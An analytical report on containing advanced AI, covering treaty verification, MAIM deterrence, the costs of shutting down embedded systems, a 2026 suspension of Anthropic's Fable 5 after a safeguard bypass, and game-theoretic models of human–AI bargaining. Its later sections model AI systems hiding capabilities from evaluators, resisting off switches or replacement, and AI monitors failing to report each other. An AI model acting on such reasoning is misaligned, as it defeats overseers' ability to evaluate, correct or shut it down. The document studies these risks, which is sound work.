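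Any inspection that proves compliance also reveals secrets. Daley takes this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is so rare. An inspector who learned enough to rule out a secret training run might also learn how a company trains its models, or where an attacker could most easily damage the building. Chips could instead use cryptography to prove how much computing they had done without revealing the details, which would expose less but leave more doubt. Better AI would let inspectors extract more from the same records, including things they were not supposed to learn, so the host might share less.

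Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thinks some AI agreements are workable but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. Rules for data centres would be easier because data centres stay in one place. A 1987 missile treaty is an encouraging precedent. Under it, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. They checked what came out of the gates but could not move freely inside. Inspectors could monitor a chip factory in much the same way.

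Plan A asks governments to accept similar doubt. It estimates that investigators could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten reports the plan's calculation that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. One co-author is less confident, and puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or looks likely to, at around 20 percent. A president would have to decide whether that risk is acceptable, and opponents at home would certainly ask for more inspections.

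The technology does not fully exist either. Astral Codex Ten says it would take one or two years to prepare. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan's own assessment lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. He adds that governments would still have to trust the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. Other critics called chip tracking Orwellian, which Astral Codex Ten disputes. Monitoring only large data centres would intrude little on ordinary people, but the 16-chip limit in Scher and colleagues' draft would affect universities and small companies.

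The superpowers left underground tests out of the 1963 test ban because they could not verify them, then moved their testing underground and carried out more than a thousand further explosions. This suggests that an AI treaty covering only declared training runs would encourage developers to look for progress in algorithms, or in clusters just below the limit.

### Can a treaty do without force?

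In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any aggressive bid to dominate through AI. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. They could begin with spying and covert interference, go on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would make such a bid. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this deterrence already exists and that governments should make it more stable, for example by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centres far from cities.

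MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A state that relies on MAIM has to strike before its rival finishes, so it must know how close the rival is, whereas a state that can retaliate after a nuclear attack does not need to know its enemy's plans in advance. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that breakthroughs in algorithms are hard to see from outside, so a government might miss the real danger or attack a harmless project. Rendall and his co-authors also note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that fear of a sudden shift in power could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

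Sabotage may not achieve much either. The Stuxnet virus destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. A developer with copies of its weights in several places could probably recover faster. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, answers the critics mainly by arguing that deterrence is better than the alternatives. That argument is strongest if no treaty is possible. It is a weaker reason to choose MAIM over a treaty, because both depend on knowing what the other side is building, and inspectors can learn more than spies without starting a war.

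MAIM falls outside nonmilitary containment, but the treaty proposals also rely partly on force. Scher and colleagues would let the coalition disrupt projects that sanctions can't stop. Plan A puts each side's machines where the other could easily seize them, so the peaceful self-destruction it proposes depends on an underlying military threat.

Sanctions are the obvious alternative to military force, but their record is mixed. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, who compiled the standard collection of cases, counted about a third as at least partly successful. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 40 successes from an earlier edition and accepted only five. These counts may understate how often sanctions work, because threats that work before any sanctions are imposed are easy to miss. Sanctions helped bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear deal, but they did not stop North Korea from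 building nuclear weapons.

AI sanctions are most promising against third countries. A small state that wanted to train a forbidden model would need chips from a supply chain that the United States, China and their partners control. If those two governments agreed, they could make a large project very difficult without military force. They would have much less power over a state that already had the chips, and little over a small group that needed only a few.

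Washington and Beijing can't punish each other so easily, since each can retaliate against the other's economy. The main penalty for cheating would be that the other side starts racing again. Whether this is enough to deter cheating depends on how soon the other side notices. Suppose *L* is 1 in the payoff table and the two countries face the same choice every year. Cheating earns 4 instead of 3 in the first year, but if the other side responds in the second, both get only 1 a year from then on. A government that values next year's payoff at more than a third of this year's should then keep the deal. If cheating stays hidden for three years, a government would have to value each year's payoff at nearly 70 percent of the previous year's for the deal to be worth keeping.

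This calculation assumes that there will be later years to respond. If one successful secret project could end the contest for good, it would be too late to resume racing, and a government that feared this would want much better inspections or the option of sabotage. A treaty not backed by force is therefore most plausible if its limits are low enough that a secret project would still need years of work when inspectors found it.

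## Can a system be contained once the economy depends on it?

The West could contain the Soviet Union without much economic loss because the two traded so little. In 1985 the Soviet Union bought about 1 percent of American exports, mostly farm products. Even this small trade constrained policy. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter cancelled the sale of 17 million tonnes of grain in January 1980. The Soviet Union bought much of what it needed from Argentina and other exporters, while American farmers complained about lost sales. Ronald Reagan had promised them to end the embargo, and he did so in April 1981, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan.

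The people who oversee AI use it every day. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. Developers also use AI models to monitor other AI models. A laboratory that had to stop using its models would lose some of the tools it needed to find out what was wrong with them.

### Use and dependence

Embedding is the degree to which firms, public services and households depend on an AI system for their ordinary work. Nobody measures it directly, and the usual figures measure use instead. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cited a Census Bureau survey in which the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey's *The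 state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier.

Investors also depend on AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, much of it on data centres. A long shutdown would hurt these companies' shareholders and lenders even if every customer found another way to work.

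A user depends on a system only to the extent that they would be worse off without it, even after switching to the best alternative. By this standard, usage figures overstate dependence. In McKinsey's survey, the share of firms reporting that AI had any effect on profits stayed at 37 percent while the use of agents spread. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. If those programmers lost their AI tools and went back to their old habits, their coding activity would fall by up to 64 percent, but releases would fall by only 23 percent.

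Dependence can also grow while use stays the same, because people lose skills they no longer practise. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22 percent of patients, down from 28 percent before the clinics had the tool. The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. If the effect is real, working without AI had become a worse fallback within a few months.

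### When does it pay to switch off?

Suppose that shutting a system down would cost *C*, and leaving it running would cause a loss *H* with probability *p*. The expected loss from leaving it running is *pH*. If a shutdown would remove the danger completely, it is worth the cost when *pH* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*.

Embedding raises *C*, because more work stops when the system does. It may also raise *H*. A model that only drafts emails can do limited damage, but it could do far more if it controlled payments or power stations. Jackson (2026), a researcher at RAND, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow to make a related point in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*.

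Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are tightly connected, because nobody can foresee how small failures will combine. Connecting AI agents to such systems could make accidents more likely and more harmful.

The threshold can therefore move either way, as these invented figures show.

| Situation | *C* | *H* | Shutdown pays if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
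| Few people use the system | $10 billion | $1 trillion | 1% |
| Many people use it, and the possible harm is unchanged | $200 billion | $1 trillion | 20% |
| Many people use it, and it also runs critical services | $200 billion | $40 trillion | 0.5% |

Suppose that moving from the first row to the second takes three years, and that *p* rises from 2 to 8 percent over that time. A shutdown would have been worthwhile at the start but is not at the end, even though the danger has quadrupled. After a move to the third row, by contrast, a government should switch the system off on much weaker evidence. It may not do so, because a minister who orders a shutdown is blamed for the disruption the same day, while nobody can see the disaster that was avoided.

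The formula also assumes that a shutdown removes all of the danger. If rival systems would still cause most of the harm, a shutdown removes only a fraction *r* of the danger and is worthwhile only when *p* exceeds *C*/(*rH*). When *r* is a tenth, the threshold is ten times as high.

Fallbacks lower *C*. Suppose a system's users would lose $2 billion a day without it, a shutdown lasts 90 days, and *H* is $1 trillion.

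| Fallback | Cost of the shutdown | Shutdown pays if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | $180 billion | 18% |
| Prevents 80% of the daily loss, starting after ten days | $52 billion | 5.2% |
| Prevents 80%, starting after one day | $37.6 billion | 3.8% |
| Prevents 95%, starting after one day | $10.9 billion | 1.1% |

These figures assume that the fallback works. If the ten-day fallback has never been tested and has a 50 percent chance of failing completely, the expected cost of the shutdown is $116 billion and the threshold is 11.6 percent. So testing the fallback could be worth more than improving it.

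Keeping a fallback ready also costs money. The one-day version that prevents 80 percent of the loss would save about $142 billion in a shutdown. If it costs $3 billion a year, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of a shutdown is above roughly 2 percent. But a company that pays for a fallback gets only part of the benefit, because the fallback also makes it easier for the government to act on a danger to everybody else. Companies will therefore tend to buy too little of this protection.

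### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to trusted organisations.

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Newstimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off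 for everyone, while its other models stayed available.

The order took the form of an "is-informed" letter, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells a company that it needs an additional export licence. According to S&P Global (2026), the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a congressional committee that such letters, unlike licence applications, do not require review by other departments. This lets the government act quickly, but fewer people check whether the order is sensible.

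The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Kessler said the government based its decision on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. If Anthropic is right, *r* was close to zero for this danger, because anyone could have used another model. The government may have been more worried about what else a user could get out of Fable 5 by similar methods.

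Most users seem to have switched to something else. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, used data from OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to many companies' models. Anthropic's share of this traffic fell from 20.7 percent in the week of the release to 17.6 percent in the last full week of June. GLM-5.2, a cheap model that the Chinese company Z.ai released four days into the suspension, reached 6.7 percent.

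The article concludes that the suspension lost Anthropic business, but its figures only partly support this. Anthropic's traffic fell by about 5 percent between those two weeks, from 5.95 trillion to 5.63 trillion tokens, but it had been about 4.6 trillion in the week before Fable 5 came out. GLM-5.2 would also have attracted users without the suspension, and OpenRouter's customers can change models more easily than most customers can.

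Some customers said that no substitute was good enough. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers, sued the government within two weeks. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", though a plaintiff has good reason to describe its losses this way. Spending data suggest that few businesses came to rely on Fable 5 even after it returned. Gizmodo's *Businesses Are Shunning Anthropic’s Fable 5 for Cheaper Models* reports that, in data from 70,000 firms, it made up 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue from business customers, far less than the older and cheaper Opus 4.8.

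On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, although the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to new models and more help with testing them.

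Officials said they restored access because of safeguards, and there is no direct evidence that pressure from users changed their minds. But they first restored the model with fewer safeguards, for organisations that used it to protect important software. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the model had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. Officials may have chosen this order only because approved organisations are easier to vet than the public, but it is also the order one would expect if they were considering *C*.

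The case shows that a government can quickly withdraw a leading model from users worldwide, as long as the developer obeys and controls every copy. It provides little evidence about dependence. As Forrester's *Total Recall* points out, most companies had not yet built Fable 5 into their products when it was withdrawn. They could also return to the models they had used the week before. The case doesn't show what would happen if a government withdrew a model that businesses had relied on for five years, or every capable model at once.

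A software failure in July 2024 gives a better idea of what happens when there is no substitute. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the failure cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Most of these companies recovered within days because engineers could repair the machines. That would not be an option if the purpose of a shutdown was to keep an AI system off.

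### What trade between rivals shows

Countries have more experience depending on rivals than on machines. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how states turn such dependence into power. Economic networks tend to grow around a few hubs because new members want to connect where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut an opponent off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). In 2012, for example, the financial messaging service SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and the European Union. The suspension of Fable 5 worked through a chokepoint in the same way, although it cut off Americans too.

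Europe's reliance on Russian gas shows how dependence on a supplier can make that supplier harder to restrain. In 2021 Russia supplied about 45 percent of the European Union's gas imports. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Union banned Russian coal from August and most Russian oil arriving by sea from December, but it did not ban gas. It started with the fuels that were easiest to replace. Russia then stopped most of the gas deliveries itself.

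German industrialists had warned that losing Russian gas would wreck the economy. In March 2022, the economist Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues had estimated that an immediate cutoff would reduce German output by 0.5 to 3 percent, because companies and households would find ways to use less gas. The lower estimates were closer to the truth. Germany opened its first terminal for liquefied gas that December, Europeans cut their gas consumption by nearly a fifth over the winter, and the German economy grew slightly in 2022. Europe was also lucky to have a mild winter, and rich enough to outbid poorer countries such as Pakistan for gas. The Brussels think tank Bruegel estimated that EU governments set aside roughly €650 billion to protect consumers from high energy prices.

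People who depend on something may therefore overestimate how much losing it would harm them. A government that believes *C* is enormous will hesitate to contain a system even when it could withstand the loss. Companies that sell or use AI would have a strong incentive to encourage that belief.

China's rare-earth controls of 2025 worked much better as leverage. In April, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and magnets made from them. In May a shortage of magnets forced Ford to close a Chicago car plant for a week. In October China announced much broader controls. At the end of that month the two countries agreed to a truce, under which China suspended the new rules for a year and the United States suspended its rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies. American dependence on Chinese minerals had led Washington to suspend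 part of its effort to contain Chinese technology.

The United States could not respond as Europe had, because there was no large world market for refined rare earths, and building mines and refineries takes years. Japan had started reducing its dependence on China earlier, after China restricted shipments in 2010. It paid for new supplies from Australia, used less and kept stockpiles, and its dependence fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over the following decade. A dependent country can still act if it can find a replacement before its stocks run out, or has the money to get through the shortage.

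A single AI model is more like gas, since a customer can often switch to a competitor within days, but AI as a whole may become more like refined rare earths. If a government had to withdraw every highly capable model, people would have to do the work instead, and training them could take as long as building a refinery. Unlike a trading partner, an AI system would not have to threaten anyone for this dependence to matter, because the disruption of losing it would discourage a shutdown even if the system had no goals.

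### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI system tries to take it. Institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have reasons to keep the population healthy, educated and reasonably content.

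AI could remove those reasons one at a time. Companies that replace workers with cheaper machines will beat those that don't, and wages will become a smaller share of the economy. A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers, and uses AI to run its offices and police its streets, will have less to fear from a strike or a protest. Culture may change too, as AI systems produce more of what people read and watch. Each change makes the others harder to resist, because the companies that benefit can spend more on lobbying and persuasion. Kulveit and his co-authors think the result could be permanent and threaten human survival.

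If they are right, the shutdown threshold will matter less, because the people who would benefit from a shutdown will no longer have the power to order one. Officials would still have the legal authority to switch off the machines, but little reason to use it on behalf of people they did not need.

Oil states offer a rough historical comparison, since a government that lives on oil revenue needs little from its citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to make countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011, having tracked countries over many decades and found no general tendency for rising oil income to make them more authoritarian. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong, which is mildly encouraging for existing democracies. But Norway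 still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and army, so its example does not show what would happen if a government did not need its people at all.

Another objection is that people whose AI systems really served them would get good warnings and advice, and would use them to protect their position. This helps if the problem is ignorance, but less if it is competition, since honest advice to a company owner might be to replace the staff before a competitor does. The owner would need an agreement that makes everyone hold back. Better advice may make such an agreement easier to design, but it does not make it binding.

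The argument also depends on how much work AI replaces and how soon. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) expect AI to spread over decades and a growing share of human work to be directing and checking it. Institutions would then still need people, and voters would have time to change the rules. AI has progressed quickly since they wrote, but the small effects on profits and software releases are closer to the slow adoption they expect. The mechanism Kulveit and his colleagues describe seems sound, but their conclusion that it leads to permanent loss of control is much more speculative.

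### Remedies

Forrester recommends that companies avoid relying on one AI provider by keeping a list of every process that uses a particular model, testing alternatives before they need them, and building software that can send work to a different provider. It warns against simply replacing an American model with a Chinese or European one, which would expose the customer to a different government. Companies would also have to ask their suppliers which models they use, since a business can depend on a model without knowing it.

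Having several suppliers helps only if they don't fail together. If two companies each have an independent 5 percent chance of being suspended at a given time, the chance that both are suspended is 0.25 percent. A 1 percent chance of an order covering the whole industry would be a larger risk. In June 2026 the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026), so one obvious alternative to Fable 5 faced restrictions in the same month. Buying the same model through several cloud companies offers even less protection. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026), notes that it does nothing against an order aimed at the model's developer.

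Having several suppliers makes it easier to contain one model but may deepen dependence on AI in general, because customers who feel protected will give AI more work. Containing a whole class of models requires a fallback outside the class, such as older software or trained staff. Ukrainian electricity companies had trained staff to fall back on in December 2015, when hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Workers drove to the substations and restored power within hours by closing the circuit breakers by hand. A company that had dismissed those workers to save money would have taken much longer to restore power.

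Regulators can require such preparations. Since January 2025, European banks and insurers have had to plan how they would leave any technology supplier that supports an important function, and to test whether they could keep operating during a disruption. These rules also cover AI services. The EU AI Act will also require that people can interrupt high-risk systems, including those that help run critical infrastructure, though this is of limited use if nobody can do the work once the system is off.

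A more precise switch would also lower *C*. Forrester suggests that Anthropic could have left Americans connected if it could have verified nationality, but Forrester considers verification far harder than it sounds. Companies would also have to collect sensitive information about their customers. A switch that turned off only the dangerous functions would be less disruptive and less intrusive. Anthropic's new filter does something like this by sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

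Keeping AI out of some critical services reduces both *C* and *H*. In the third row of the first table, *C* is $200 billion and *H* is $40 trillion. Suppose that limits on use reduce them to $50 billion and $1 trillion. If *p* is 2 percent, the expected loss from leaving the system on falls from $800 billion to $20 billion, even though the threshold rises from 0.5 to 5 percent. A government that can't trust itself to order a shutdown in time should probably prefer this remedy, because it works without anyone having to make that decision.

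It also requires giving up the most in years when nothing goes wrong. A hospital that limits its use of AI may treat fewer patients, and a company that keeps extra staff may lose customers to one that doesn't. Jackson argues that the ability to withstand AI failures could become a competitive advantage, because the benefit left after accidents is what matters in the long run. That is plausible where failures are frequent enough for customers to notice which companies cope well. If disasters are rare, careless companies could undercut careful ones for years before one happened, so the limits would have to apply to every company.

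## Does mutual dependence restrain an AI or free it?

People who depend on an AI system will hesitate to switch it off. But the system also depends on people to make its chips, generate its electricity and repair its data centres. If both sides would lose from a break, perhaps neither would risk one. To examine this hope, several philosophers and economists treat the AI as a party with its own goals that bargains with humans over resources.

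This is an assumption, since nobody has shown that present systems have lasting goals of their own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on a task OpenAI had given them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) assumes only that AI systems behave as if they had goals, which may differ from those their developers intended, and makes no claim about the systems' inner states. If AI remains a tool, the other party to the bargain is whoever controls it.

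### Why bargains fail

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some deal that both would prefer. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, set out the standard model of why states sometimes fight anyway. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies it to AI systems with roughly human-level power. Goldstein writes about violent conflict, but the same reasoning applies to other breakdowns that harm both sides, such as a long shutdown.

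Suppose A and B must divide a pot worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, and the war destroys a fraction *d* of the pot before the winner takes the rest. A can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting, and B can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). If *p* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.2, A expects 0.24 and B expects 0.56. B does better than fighting as long as A gets less than 0.44, so both sides prefer any division that gives A between 0.24 and 0.44 to fighting.

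In general, A's share can lie anywhere between *p*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The width of this range is *d*, the amount that peace saves. Goldstein's paper misstates the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which is what B expects from fighting. In the example, that limit would let A have 56 percent, but B would rather fight than accept the remaining 44 percent.

The deal can fail if the two sides misjudge their strength. If A thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning and B thinks A's chance is 30 percent, A will demand at least 0.48, while B will offer at most 0.44. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AI. Nobody can tell from benchmark scores who would win a conflict, there are no earlier conflicts to learn from, and either side may bluff. People who can't imagine an AI as an opponent may assume they would win.

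A deal can also fail because power is shifting. Suppose humans and an AI will divide a pot worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. A war now would destroy a fifth of both pots, and the winner would take the rest. Humans have an 80 percent chance of winning now but only 20 percent next year. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 to them. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 1 this year, and next year the AI need only offer them the 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 they would expect from fighting then. Peace is worth at most 1.16 to them, so they fight now.

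The AI would promise humans 0.4 next year to prevent this war. But by then it could expect 0.64 from fighting, so it would have no reason to settle for the remaining 0.6. The same commitment problem threatens treaties between rival states, and the speed at which AI systems improve makes it worse.

Goldstein's other cause of failure is a lack of focal points, limits that both sides recognise without discussing them. In a war between states, armies might stop at a river or refrain from using gas because each expects the other to do the same. Such limits work best when both sides have something similar to protect. An AI may have no cities or civilians, and its data centres may stand in the middle of human cities. The lack of focal points is more a reason for a conflict to escalate than for it to start.

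### Bargaining over an off switch

Humans might offer an AI a share of resources if it accepts an off switch, but the switch would weaken the AI's bargaining position. Suppose the AI now has a 50 percent chance of winning a conflict, and the switch would reduce this to 10 percent. If conflict destroys a fifth of the resources, the AI's expected payoff from fighting falls from 40 percent of the original total to 8 percent. Humans could promise to keep giving it 40 percent, but once they had the switch, they could cut its share to 8 percent and the AI would gain nothing by fighting.

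Goldstein points out that a right to self-improvement raises the same problem in reverse. If humans let an AI improve itself a little, it enters the next negotiation slightly stronger. States have similar trouble dividing strategic territory such as the Golan Heights, because whoever holds the high ground can demand more later.

Most containment measures also affect future bargaining power. An AI with goals of its own would therefore have reason to resist a cap on its compute even if the cap did not hinder it today. This is a reason to impose such measures early, while systems are too weak to resist them. Goldstein recommends limiting how fast capabilities grow and measuring them better. He also suggests giving AI systems a territory, possibly Antarctica, so that both sides have a border to respect. The border might provide a focal point, but the territory would also give the AI a base that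 humans do not control.

### Leverage in Mohseni's model

Goldstein asks whether humans and AI would avoid war, while Mohseni asks whether a peaceful deal would leave humans at least as well off as they were before AI. It might not, because bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, and for humans that could be less than they had before AI.

His model divides one unit of resources between humans, who get a share *x*, and an AI, which gets the rest. Three quantities matter most:

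- θ is the AI's independence, the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human help. If θ is 0, it can produce nothing alone, and if θ is 1, it doesn't need people at all.
- γ is the loss that humans could impose on the AI if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most it could produce.
- *x*_h is the share of resources that humans need to be as well off as before AI. It may be small, because AI can help people do more with what they have.

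Suppose the AI does not care about humans and could produce *K* if it had all the resources and full human cooperation. Without a deal, it produces θ*K* and loses γ*K*, which leaves it with (θ − γ)*K*. With a deal that gives humans enough to keep working, it gets (1 − *x*)*K*. It therefore prefers the deal only if *x* is less than 1 − θ + γ. Humans need at least *x*_h, so a deal can leave them no worse off than before AI only if

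*x*_h < 1 − θ + γ.

The right-hand side is human leverage. Humans can withhold their contribution, worth 1 − θ, and impose a loss of γ. *K* cancels out, so greater capability does not by itself change the condition. Greater capability matters if it makes the AI more independent or makes human sanctions relatively smaller.

Suppose *x*_h is 0.2 and the share needed to keep people working is at most 0.2. If humans can't impose any loss, θ must stay below 0.8. If the AI is completely independent, γ must exceed 0.2.

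| Independence θ | Loss humans can impose γ | Most the AI would concede | Enough for humans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | No |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Yes |

The last row describes deterrence. The AI would do better if humans did not exist, and it leaves them their share only to avoid the loss they could impose. This protection is likely to weaken as the AI's productive capacity grows. If humans can destroy output worth 30 and the AI can produce 100, γ is 0.3. If the AI can later produce 1,000 and humans can still destroy only 30, γ falls to 0.03.

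A "yes" in the table means an acceptable deal exists, not that the AI will offer it. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give humans just enough to stop them from walking away or to keep them working, whichever takes more. In one path Mohseni calculates, *x*_h is one-third, so an acceptable deal exists until θ reaches about 0.67. But the AI's bargaining power grows along the path, and humans fall below their old standard of living when θ is only about 0.34.

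Human dependence on AI makes this worse. If people have lost the skills to manage without AI, a breakdown in bargaining harms them more, and they will accept a smaller share to prevent it. Dependence therefore restrains the AI only to the extent that the AI depends on humans, and the AI becomes freer as humans depend on it more.

An AI that cared about human welfare might leave people enough even when they had no leverage. Mohseni calculates how much weight it would have to give their welfare relative to its own goal. With *x*_h at 0.2 and a fully independent AI, the weight must be at least 24 percent when *K* is 1, 76 percent when *K* is 10 and 97 percent when *K* is 100. The exact numbers depend on the units, but the requirement approaches 100 percent only if the AI's goal is insatiable, so that extra resources become ever more valuable to it, and an AI that could eventually have enough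 would need to give human welfare much less weight.

### Concealment, sanctions and chokepoints

Humans could keep their leverage by halting AI development before systems become too independent. In Mohseni's model, they do this when they expect a worse deal later than they have now, even if continuing could have benefited both sides. A binding promise from the AI would prevent that loss, but humans would have to obtain it while they could still halt development.

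Humans also need to know how capable the AI is. Suppose they halt every system they know to be highly capable, and that being allowed to continue is worth 10 to such a system. If evaluators detect 60 percent of attempts to hide capability, hiding brings an expected gain of 4. The AI will therefore hide its abilities if the drawbacks of doing so total less than 4. In Mohseni's model, this is true whether or not the AI cares about humans, as long as capable systems are rare enough that people keep running the ones that appear weak. Concealment is then not evidence of bad intentions, and humans cannot tell from tests which systems to halt.

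Mohseni concludes that humans should not base the decision to halt on capability alone. Developers might also train systems to be honest, which would make hiding less worthwhile. In his model honesty matters only for that reason, so the result would not apply to an AI that refused to deceive people.

Even if one AI treats people well, others may not. Suppose caring variants leave humans 20 percent of their resources, uncaring ones keep everything, and variants with more resources spread faster. If humans catch an uncaring variant with probability *q* and then remove half of its resources, it loses a fraction 0.5*q* of them on average. Uncaring variants spread faster than caring ones unless that loss is at least 20 percent, so monitors have to catch at least 40 percent of uncaring variants.

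The problem is harder when AI systems do the monitoring, as they already do at some developers. Suppose caring monitors catch 80 percent of the uncaring variants they examine, but uncaring monitors report nothing. Uncaring variants then die out if they make up less than half of the population, but take over if they make up more. Mohseni therefore wants monitors from outside the population they watch. His assumption about what spreads could be wrong for commercial AI, because companies decide which models to copy. He counts a developer retiring a model or a customer leaving as a sanction, but these help only if people can tell which models are uncaring.

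Dependence also gives a supplier leverage only if nobody can undercut it. If two countries can each provide the chips that an AI needs, the AI can play them off against each other until the winning country is no better off than it would be without a deal. This happens even if the AI would stop working without chips. A coalition could prevent it by controlling the supply jointly, just as a chip embargo on a rival state works only if the other suppliers join.

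The leverage would then belong to the coalition rather than to humanity. Mohseni calculates an example in which a small elite controls what the AI depends on. The elite remains better off than before AI until θ exceeds 0.92, even if the AI does not care about anyone. When θ is only 0.5, the rest of the population remains better off only if the AI cares a great deal. The whole gap at θ = 0.5 comes from his assumptions that the rest of the population has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. The example still shows why a government that firmly controls chips might protect only itself.

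### Contracts and property for AI

Chesterman objected to legal personality for AI because it would let companies avoid responsibility. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) defends a version of legal personality as a way to prevent conflict between humans and AIs, which it argues current law makes more likely. If an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent, the owner would prefer a replacement with an 80 percent overlap. The AI therefore has reason to resist being replaced, which gives humans more reason to act quickly, and the two sides end up in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

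Threatening punishment would not help much, because an AI that already expects to be shut down has little more to lose. A right not to be shut down would not solve the problem either. Humans could not credibly promise to respect it as the AI became more capable, and it would benefit the AI only at humans' expense.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. They have in mind billions of ordinary bargains, in which people might, for example, give an AI computing power for its own projects in return for a cure for a cancer. Property rights would let the AI keep what it earned, and each bargain would give both sides something to lose from a conflict. Salib and Goldstein do not propose one large contract to keep the peace, because a successful attack would leave nobody to enforce it.

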